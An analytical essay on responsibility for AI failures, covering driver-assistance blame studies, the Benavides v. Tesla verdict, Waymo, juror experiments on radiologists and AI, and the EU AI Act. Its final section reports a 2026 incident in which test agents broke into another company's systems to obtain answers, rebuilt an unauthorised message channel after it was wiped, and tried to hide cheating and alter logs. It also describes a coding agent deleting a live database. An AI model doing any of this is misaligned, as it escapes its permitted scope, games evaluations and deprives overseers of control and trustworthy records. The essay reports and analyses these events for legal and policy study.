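Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, studied cars with only one driver, either a human or a machine. In their first study, 198 participants each read six stories about crashes in simple or complex situations. The second study, in which 317 participants each read five stories, added novel situations, such as having to cross the central line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle. Participants blamed both kinds of driver less when the situation was harder. In the second study, average blame was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

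Participants also blamed the machine somewhat more than the human for the same mistake, though in the second study the result for simple situations was inconclusive. This is odd because they rated the same situations as more difficult for a machine. If difficulty excuses a driver, they should have blamed the machine less. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard, but had no data to test this. Participants could rate only the driver, so they may also have meant some of the blame for the company that put the car on the road.

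The two papers are compatible, because people may judge a machine harshly when it drives alone but more gently when a human was supposed to be watching it. The second pattern is more worrying for Level 2 cars. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found that people blame drivers of these cars even for crashes the drivers can't reasonably avoid.

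These experiments are several years old, and their participants had little experience of driverless cars. People who now ride in them every week might answer differently.

### When a warning system shares responsibility

Some AI systems in cars only give warnings. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver whose AI assistant gave advice by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible for a crash when the assistant was active than when it was inactive, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated the wheel.

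In a second study, 194 people read the same crash stories without the AI label. The warning system's rating did not rise when the system was active, and may have fallen slightly. Participants in both studies called the system a tool, but they assigned a share of the responsibility only to the AI tool.

Longin and colleagues also conclude that a mechanical system doesn't reduce the driver's responsibility, but their data don't clearly support this. The driver's rating fell by 17 points when the mechanical system was active. This drop wasn't significant in their main statistical model, but its confidence interval excludes zero and overlaps with the interval for the AI version. Participants also weren't randomly assigned to the two versions, which were tested on separate groups at different times. The evidence is stronger that people hold an AI responsible in a role where they don't hold a mechanical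 device responsible.

When the driver avoided the crash, participants also rated the active AI about as responsible as the driver, and 86 points more responsible than when the car crashed. Their rating of the driver hardly changed with the outcome. An assistant can therefore get much more credit for a success than blame for a failure, even when it only advises the driver.

### What drivers infer from a name

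A driver who thinks a Level 2 system is a Level 4 system won't supervise it properly. In *What's in a name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, reported a survey of more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems. Respondents learned the systems' names but not who made them or what they did. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others.

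One of the other systems, General Motors' Super Cruise, was designed for hands-free driving on certain roads and used a camera to check that the driver was looking ahead. Respondents were nevertheless most confident about hands-free driving with Autopilot, which required hands on the wheel. Some had probably heard of Autopilot in the news, so Tesla's reputation may explain part of the difference.

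The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, another US research group, avoided that problem by inventing two names, AutonoDrive and DriveAssist, for the same real system. One group heard about AutonoDrive's abilities, and the other heard about DriveAssist's limits and the driver's duties. People in the AutonoDrive group were more likely to overestimate what the system could do. Both the name and the briefing differed between the groups, so the experiment shows the effect of marketing as a whole.

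According to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*, groups of Tesla buyers have sued the company, accusing it of false promises about its cars' self-driving abilities. Tesla replies that there is no proof that all of them saw the statement in question on its website. That defence would be harder to use against a claim about a misleading product name, because every buyer sees the name.

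### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S home on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old student who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her friend Dillon Angulo.

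McGee had misused the car. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the instructions told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without cross traffic, and he was pressing the accelerator in an area with a 45 mph limit. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had shut off 23 times because he ignored its warnings to pay attention, including once on that drive. Each time, he could turn it back on by shifting into park and then back into drive.

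The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have expected such misuse and designed the car to prevent it. They said Autopilot shouldn't have worked on a road it wasn't designed for, and the car did too little to check that the driver was watching. They also cited a statement by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that its cars had "superhuman sensors", and a 2016 Tesla video that said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much.

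In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Hoodline (2026) puts the total compensation at $129 million. Tesla owed only its own share, about $42.6 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists $19.5 million of this for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. McGee wasn't a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs.

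Both the driver and the car had failed, and the jury blamed the driver more, which matches what Awad and colleagues found. But Tesla had to pay far more than its share of the fault would suggest, because the jury also awarded punitive damages. Those were based on the company's conduct rather than on how much of the crash the car caused.

In most US states, the result of such a case would also depend on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. Under most states' rules, a driver who was injured by the same mistake and found 67% at fault would recover nothing from the other party.

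### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that supports Tesla, filed its own arguments in July and then listed the appeal as pending.

Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It fails the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the car passed both. The plaintiffs wanted it to have three features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The brief says that none of these was standard in 2019, that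 no car then on sale would have prevented the crash, and that such braking could cause collisions by reacting to hazards that weren't there.

The argument about braking is serious, because a safety feature that often brakes for nothing can do more harm than good. The other arguments don't rebut the plaintiffs' simplest proposal, a longer lockout after a driver ignores the warnings. One of their experts said this would have prevented the crash. Tesla's car already locked drivers out, so the change would have needed no new technology. Marquette University Law School reports that Tesla called the idea too speculative. McGee might have dropped his phone even without Autopilot, but he would have had more reason to keep looking at the road.

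The first test also makes beliefs about capability part of the law. If a company's marketing leads ordinary people to expect a car to stop by itself, a car that doesn't stop is less safe than they expect. The Chamber's lawyers say that everyone knew drivers had to stay alert, but the survey on Autopilot's name suggests that many people were less sure. According to the defence law firm WSHB, the judge dismissed the plaintiffs' negligent misrepresentation claim over the marketing because Tesla owed no direct duty to bystanders who hadn't relied on its statements. Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that the jury should never have heard Musk's statements.

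The appeal could also cut the punitive damages. Tesla argues that Florida law limits them to three times the compensation awarded against it, which would be about $128 million (3 × $42.6 million). The $200 million award would be well below a limit of three times the full $129 million. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive award.

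### Waymo and the absence of a driver

A driverless taxi has no human driver who could be given 67% of the blame. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

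Waymo produced this comparison itself, and the result depends on how it estimated the human crash rate. Drivers don't report every minor crash to the police, so an analyst has to decide how many unreported crashes to add. The figure also covers only the places and conditions in which Waymo operates, so it doesn't show how the cars would do on icy country roads. It counts every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever caused it, so some of the 18 could be other drivers' fault.

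The comparison is also less informative about deaths. Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, or about three per 270 million miles. With numbers this small, even a large difference from human drivers could be due to chance. These limits make the size of Waymo's advantage debatable, but modest errors in the human estimate wouldn't erase an 82% reduction.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix, as Carscoops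 reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

The ban may track capability even though the cars crash less than people do, because a low average crash rate can hide a dangerous weakness in rare situations, such as a closed freeway with workers on it. All of Waymo's cars run similar software, so a mistake one car makes in a construction zone is likely to recur in others. A regulator who waited for an injury to show up in the averages would act too late to prevent it.

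There was no driver to blame, so the regulator turned directly to the company. The comparison with Tesla suggests that having a human supervisor affects where people look for fault, independently of how well the car drives.

### A radiologist who misses what the AI found

Medicine offers a more direct test of whether people adjust their blame when they learn how accurate a system is. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the experiment in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in one of two invented lawsuits against a radiologist, who had missed either bleeding in the brain or lung cancer. Each participant read one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

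| What jurors read about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. An AI that also missed the problem didn't significantly help or harm the defence, but an AI that found it made jurors much more likely to side against the radiologist. In the brain-bleed case, the error rates lowered support for the patient by 16 percentage points when the AI had missed the bleed and by 24 when it had found it. In the cancer case, the falls were only about 7 and 6 points, and with roughly 136 people in each group, chance could easily produce differences that small.

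In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that AI makes mistakes. This explanation fits the brain-bleed results, but it doesn't show that the jurors' new judgements were better.

Learning about the 1% rate should make jurors more lenient. If a system that rarely clears an abnormal scan cleared this one, the bleed was probably hard to see. The 50% rate is a weaker excuse than it sounds. Half of the scans the AI flags do show a bleed, so a radiologist who dismisses an alarm without a good reason is taking a large risk with the patient's life. A flagged patient is far more likely to have a bleed than an average one, whereas a coin toss would flag healthy and bleeding patients at the same rate. Jurors may have heard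 "50%" and wrongly concluded that the alarm was no better than a coin toss.

An AI's error rate can look very different depending on how it is calculated. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, the AI detected 95.9% of brain bleeds and wrongly flagged 12.65% of scans without one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a bleed. The AI would flag about 96 of them and miss 4. It would also flag about 114 of the 900 patients without a bleed, so about 54% of its 210 alarms would be false. Only about 0.5% of the scans it cleared would show a bleed. These rates are close to the ones Bernstein's jurors read.

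Lawyers for the patient and the radiologist could both truthfully describe this system to a jury, one by saying that it finds 96% of bleeds and the other by saying that more than half of its alarms are false. To help jurors use such figures properly, a judge should make sure they hear both, along with how common bleeds are among the patients scanned.

The radiologists in that comparison did better than the AI on its own, finding 98.9% of bleeds and wrongly reporting one in only 0.17% of the other scans. The AI detected all 12 bleeds that they missed, and they diagnosed all 45 that the AI missed. Cases like the one in Bernstein's first lawsuit therefore do happen, but they are rare compared with cases in which the radiologist is right and the AI is wrong.

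### The pressure to agree with the machine

Jurors see the case in which the radiologist overruled the AI and was wrong, but not the false alarms that radiologists correctly dismissed. Baird warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients then face worry and unnecessary tests. The patient in the brain-bleed story received t-PA, which treats strokes caused by blood clots but is dangerous if there is bleeding. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm about bleeding could therefore also deprive a stroke patient of a treatment they need.

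Bernstein's team then tested whether a change in procedure could reduce this pressure. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had found. When the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. When the radiologist read the scan without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did. Jurors could reasonably treat the second reading as a sign of care. But reading twice takes more of the radiologist's time, and the experiment didn't measure how many bleeds radiologists would catch that way.

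*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on treatment decisions. In it, 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors considered the case of a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed by her chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

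| Dose the patient received | AI's advice | Americans | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard | The other dose | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Same dose | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | The other dose | 4.74 | 5.31 |

The AI's agreement raised Americans' ratings by about 0.4 points for either dose. That effect is modest, but participants knew only that the hospital used the AI routinely, not how often it was right. German doctors, who resemble the court-appointed experts whose opinions often decide such cases in Germany, also rated the non-standard dose higher when the AI had recommended it. Their ratings for the standard dose differed too little to rule out chance.

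Tacconelli and colleagues see this as good news for medical AI, because fear of lawsuits needn't stop doctors from following its advice. But it is good news only if the advice is good, since a doctor who expects agreement with an AI to help in court has a reason to follow it even when it is wrong.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite signs that it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

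Doctors who saw the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw the altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on each of them. The doctors who saw altered recommendations also named the correct diagnosis as their first choice less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

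However, every doctor in the trial had AI advice. Good advice may have raised one group's scores while bad advice lowered the other's, so the trial doesn't show how much worse the misled doctors did than they would have without it. The trial also had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the training helped, though the training didn't solve the problem.

Experience also helps doctors resist wrong AI suggestions, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave readers a reason to trust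 the system.

Doctors don't always follow AI this closely in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, some of whom talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers found no detectable difference between the notes doctors wrote with and without the chatbot's help, which is evidence that the doctors didn't copy its output wholesale. But the researchers didn't introduce errors to see whether doctors would catch them, and comparing the notes as a whole could miss a few cases where a doctor accepted a bad suggestion.

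### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the plane. Much of the public discussion concerned the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

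The same pattern appears in a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. The safety operator had been looking at a phone, which US investigators called the probable cause. But they also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

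Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone is sometimes applied too widely. It covers only people who had little control over what went wrong and took most of the blame anyway. McGee took most of the blame in *Benavides*, but he chose to use Autopilot on the wrong kind of road and to look for his phone. The verdict also cost Tesla far more than its share of the fault, so he hardly shielded the company. The idea fits drivers like those in Beckers and colleagues' study much better, because people still blamed them even though they were paying attention and had no time to react.

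In Bernstein's experiment, jurors were not significantly more lenient toward the radiologist when the AI also missed the bleed than when there was no AI, so its failure took little blame off the doctor. But the doctor had full control over the diagnosis, and because jurors could rate only the doctor, we can't tell whether they would also have blamed the hospital or the company that sold the AI. Jurors were harshest when the doctor overruled a correct AI, which differs from the case Elish described, where a person absorbs the blame for a faulty system.

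### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, overrule it, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

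These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and the later date to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 14 largely doesn't cover cars, because separate rules govern their approval, but the evidence from driving is still relevant to what a human supervisor can be expected to do.

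Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and were free to ignore the AI, but the deliberately inserted errors still lowered their scores. A company could satisfy the wording about awareness with a training course and an on-screen warning, with little effect on how many mistakes its staff catch.

The power to overrule the system is more useful, but it carries a legal risk that Article 14 doesn't address. A doctor who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong is worse off in front of jurors than one who had no AI. Hospitals that want doctors to use their own judgement could record how often staff overrule the system and how often those decisions are right. A court could then see the correct decisions as well as the one that led to the lawsuit.

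The duty to understand the system's abilities has better support, since error rates changed how jurors judged the radiologist in the brain-bleed case. But the same system can have an error rate of 4%, 13% or 54%, depending on how error is defined. Developers should therefore state how many problems the system misses and how many of its alarms are false, for patients like those the hospital treats.

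Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and regulators could measure whether it is. A hospital could mix a few test scans with known errors in the AI's output into each radiologist's ordinary work, with safeguards so that no patient is affected, and count how many errors the radiologist corrects. Airports already test baggage screeners this way by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If radiologists catch very few of the errors, the hospital should change the procedure, for example by having them read each scan before they see the AI's result.

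Level 2 driving is harder to fix this way, because a driver can't form an independent judgement first and check the car's steering afterwards. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* proposed better remedies for this case, such as preventing drivers from using the system on unsuitable roads and locking out those who repeatedly ignore its warnings. Both shift some of the burden from drivers, who can only try to stay alert, to the manufacturer, which can change every car it sells.

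## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to obtain the test's answers. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents for this test. OpenAI's staff could not have watched each agent the way a driver supervises one car. Companies, journalists, politicians and lawyers have since described the event in ways that assign responsibility differently.

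### What people called it

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". It called the incident unprecedented, emphasised the models' skill, and disclosed that it had loosened the safeguards.

By late August, OpenAI was writing more about its own part in the incident. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that, under reduced safeguards, took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". "Misaligned" means that a model's behaviour differs from what its developer wanted, but it leaves open whether the fault lies with the model, its training or the people who ran the test. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and evidence that AI agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". These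 claims may be true, but they also present OpenAI's failure as a problem that everybody shares.

Many journalists used the word "rogue". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote of agents that "escaped [OpenAI's] control". Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, described agents breaking into companies "on their own". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), however, criticised the word as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but hides more important issues. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focused instead on OpenAI's monitoring and the warning signs it missed.

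Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, rejected the idea of rogue agents. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, he answered a question about a different incident, in which an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government health portal. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) quotes him as saying he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and the idea that they "have wills and desires of their own". Ferguson said that in many of these cases the audit trails (records of what a system was told and what it did) showed that the agents "were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared an agent to a hammer and said the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

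### Did the agents do what they were told?

Ferguson's description fits the goal of the July test. OpenAI's staff told the models to find and exploit weaknesses in test software, and the models were still trying to pass that test when they entered Hugging Face. But nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. In excerpts OpenAI has published from the agents' written reasoning, one agent noted that its instructions covered the test's target and not Hugging Face. Another called its access "arguably unauthorized" but added "Yet goal solution". As in Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking story, people set the goal and the AI chose a criminal means.

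A model's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its behaviour, and OpenAI chose the excerpts. But the agents' response to losing a way to communicate is also evidence of intention. They had been exchanging messages through a channel that OpenAI hadn't authorised. In early July, OpenAI's staff wiped the channel while repairing an outage, and within days the agents had built another.

The agents also acted on a false belief. Most of them already had the correct answer to their task, but they thought the test would check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the intrusion did not improve their scores. Someone who knew only how OpenAI scored the test would have predicted that the agents would stop once they had the answer, while someone who knew what they believed about the scoring would have predicted that they would continue. Dennett's intentional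 stance is useful in cases like this. The agents had written the belief down in their messages to each other, so the explanation wasn't invented afterwards.

Liu reports that Chris Painter, head of the AI evaluation group METR, told senators that the agents spent days trying to hide their cheating and tried to interfere with logs. No instruction explains this behavior, and it makes audit trails less dependable than Ferguson assumed, because an agent that can alter a log can remove the evidence of what it did. A company that wants to rely on such records has to keep them where its agents can't reach them.

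Models have also tried to cheat in other tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, recorded attempted cheating in 12.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs in its cybersecurity tests and 7.8% of Claude Mythos Preview's. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July intrusion, although an unreleased OpenAI model did most of it. These rates depend on what the testers count as cheating, and people can disagree about whether a shortcut breaks the rules. Even so, the rates suggest that models do not simply do as they are told.

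Ferguson could reply that cheating is a defect, like a saw that kicks back, and that a defective tool is still a tool. That is a good answer to people who think the models have wills of their own, but it gives up his claim that the agents did what they were told. It also changes the remedy from giving clearer instructions to having the manufacturer repair or withdraw the tool.

### What OpenAI's staff decided

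The institute's figures also don't fit the idea of a rogue model very well. GPT-5.6 Sol made no recorded attempt to cheat in 87.4% of its runs, and one would expect more attempts from a system determined to break the rules whenever it could.

The decisions of OpenAI's staff are stronger evidence against that idea. OpenAI and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe several points at which people could have acted differently:

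| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| May and June | Training sometimes rewarded models for getting answers by unintended methods |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the unauthorised channel, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Security staff began investigating the outage, and testing later resumed |
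| 19 July | Another alert led staff to start stopping the test runs |

The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know what the other team had seen in May. The company had most of the information it needed, even if no single person saw the whole pattern and ignored it. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The design of the test also contributed. It had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages during the intrusion. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. If OpenAI had removed tasks that might have no solution, or rewarded agents for reporting that they were stuck, fewer agents might have looked for answers elsewhere.

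The models' behaviour also depended heavily on the conditions they ran in. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, quotes OpenAI's finding that the propensity to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" when a model runs with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions. A model with a settled aim of breaking into computers would probably not lose that aim so easily. But "can" suggests that the drop isn't always so large, and even a small propensity matters at scale. If a model compromised infrastructure in one run out of 100, a hundredfold drop would still leave 100 cases in a million runs.

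Other agents may have been part of those conditions. Painter testified that roughly 1,200 agents joined the shared message board and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. Those 700 were 7% of all the agents in the test. If all of them had joined the board, they were 58% of the agents on it. Agents on the board may have led each other to take part, or the agents most inclined to cheat may have been the most likely to join it.

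A smaller incident in April 2026 had a similar mixture of causes. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had trouble with its login details and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the company's live database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and doing so broke written rules. But it could do this only because it found an access key to the company's cloud storage that someone had left in an unrelated file.

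### Why hacking law fits badly

At the same Senate hearing, on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident. He said the result would read like a criminal indictment that included a confession. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) explains why prosecutors would still struggle to bring a case.

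The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. An employee who broke into Hugging Face would have known those facts, and a court could usually treat the employee's intent as the company's if the employee was doing the company's work. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so prosecutors can't charge it, and US law has no established rule that treats its goals as its operator's intent. Prosecutors can charge people at OpenAI, but no one has shown that any of them intended the break-in.

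Mens rea is therefore hard to establish for either the agents or OpenAI's staff. The agents' behaviour looks intentional, in that they pursued an outcome and in some cases noted that they might lack permission, but they can't be defendants. Attempts to hide evidence would normally help to prove a human defendant's guilty mind, but the agents' attempts prove nothing about the state of mind of OpenAI's staff. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't consider a charge under the Act as it stands.

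Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, disagrees. Kajunju argues that only the first company to which this happened could say it didn't know its models could do such a thing, so a repeat would be at least "knowing". The argument has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. But criminal law usually distinguishes knowledge from recklessness. People cause a result knowingly if they are practically certain it will follow, and recklessly if they are aware of a substantial risk and take it anyway. A company that runs a similar test today is aware of a risk, which is closer to recklessness, and the Act requires the access itself to be intentional. Kajunju's argument would be much stronger against a company that repeated the July test with the same safeguards.

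Prosecutors might also try to combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to do this when a bank had failed to report large cash transactions. Combining the warnings from May and June could show that OpenAI knew its agents were getting around their restrictions, but it wouldn't show that anyone meant them to enter Hugging Face.

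### Negligence and consumer protection

Negligence law avoids this problem because liability depends on whether a company took reasonable care, not on whether it meant harm. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under that formula, a company is careless if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

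Suppose better isolation for a test costs $500,000 and would prevent a break-in that would cause $20 million in losses. If the chance of a break-in is 1%, the expected loss is $200,000, and the company can reasonably skip the precaution. If more capable models raise the chance to 10%, the expected loss is $2 million, and skipping it is negligent. The company's duty of care therefore depends on what its models can do and tend to do, whether or not they have minds.

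A negligence claim also needs a plaintiff who has suffered a loss, and many states restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial. Hugging Face would be the obvious plaintiff, but it worked with OpenAI on the investigation, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for the collaboration.

The FTC can enforce consumer protection law even if the victim is unwilling to sue. It can act against a business practice as unfair if the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. It can also act against deceptive claims, for example if a company misled customers about its safeguards. It doesn't have to prove in either case that the company intended harm.

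News of an FTC inquiry came on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a voluntary AI accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and METR as the subjects of the inquiry. It reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. The FTC planned to seek information and testimony from executives across the industry, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. By mid-October it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Washenko (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

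The FTC may find it hard to prove substantial injury to consumers. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data and that the agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face. Ferguson has argued for a demanding standard. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, partly because he thought the agency hadn't shown substantial injury. The agency withdrew the order after he became chairman.

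Still, his positions on Rytr and on rogue agents are consistent. Rytr only sold a tool, and its customers would have been the ones posting fake reviews, whereas OpenAI was running its own models when they entered Hugging Face.

Even if the FTC won, it generally couldn't fine a company for a first unfair practice. The more likely result would be an order on how the company must run its tests, with fines if it disobeyed.

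### The lawsuits

States and private groups haven't waited for the FTC. In August, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court to forbid OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's computers without permission, and isn't asking for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

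*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's central argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". But California's law applies to people who act knowingly, so even if a judge accepts that the agents' acts were OpenAI's, the group may still have to show who at OpenAI had the necessary knowledge.

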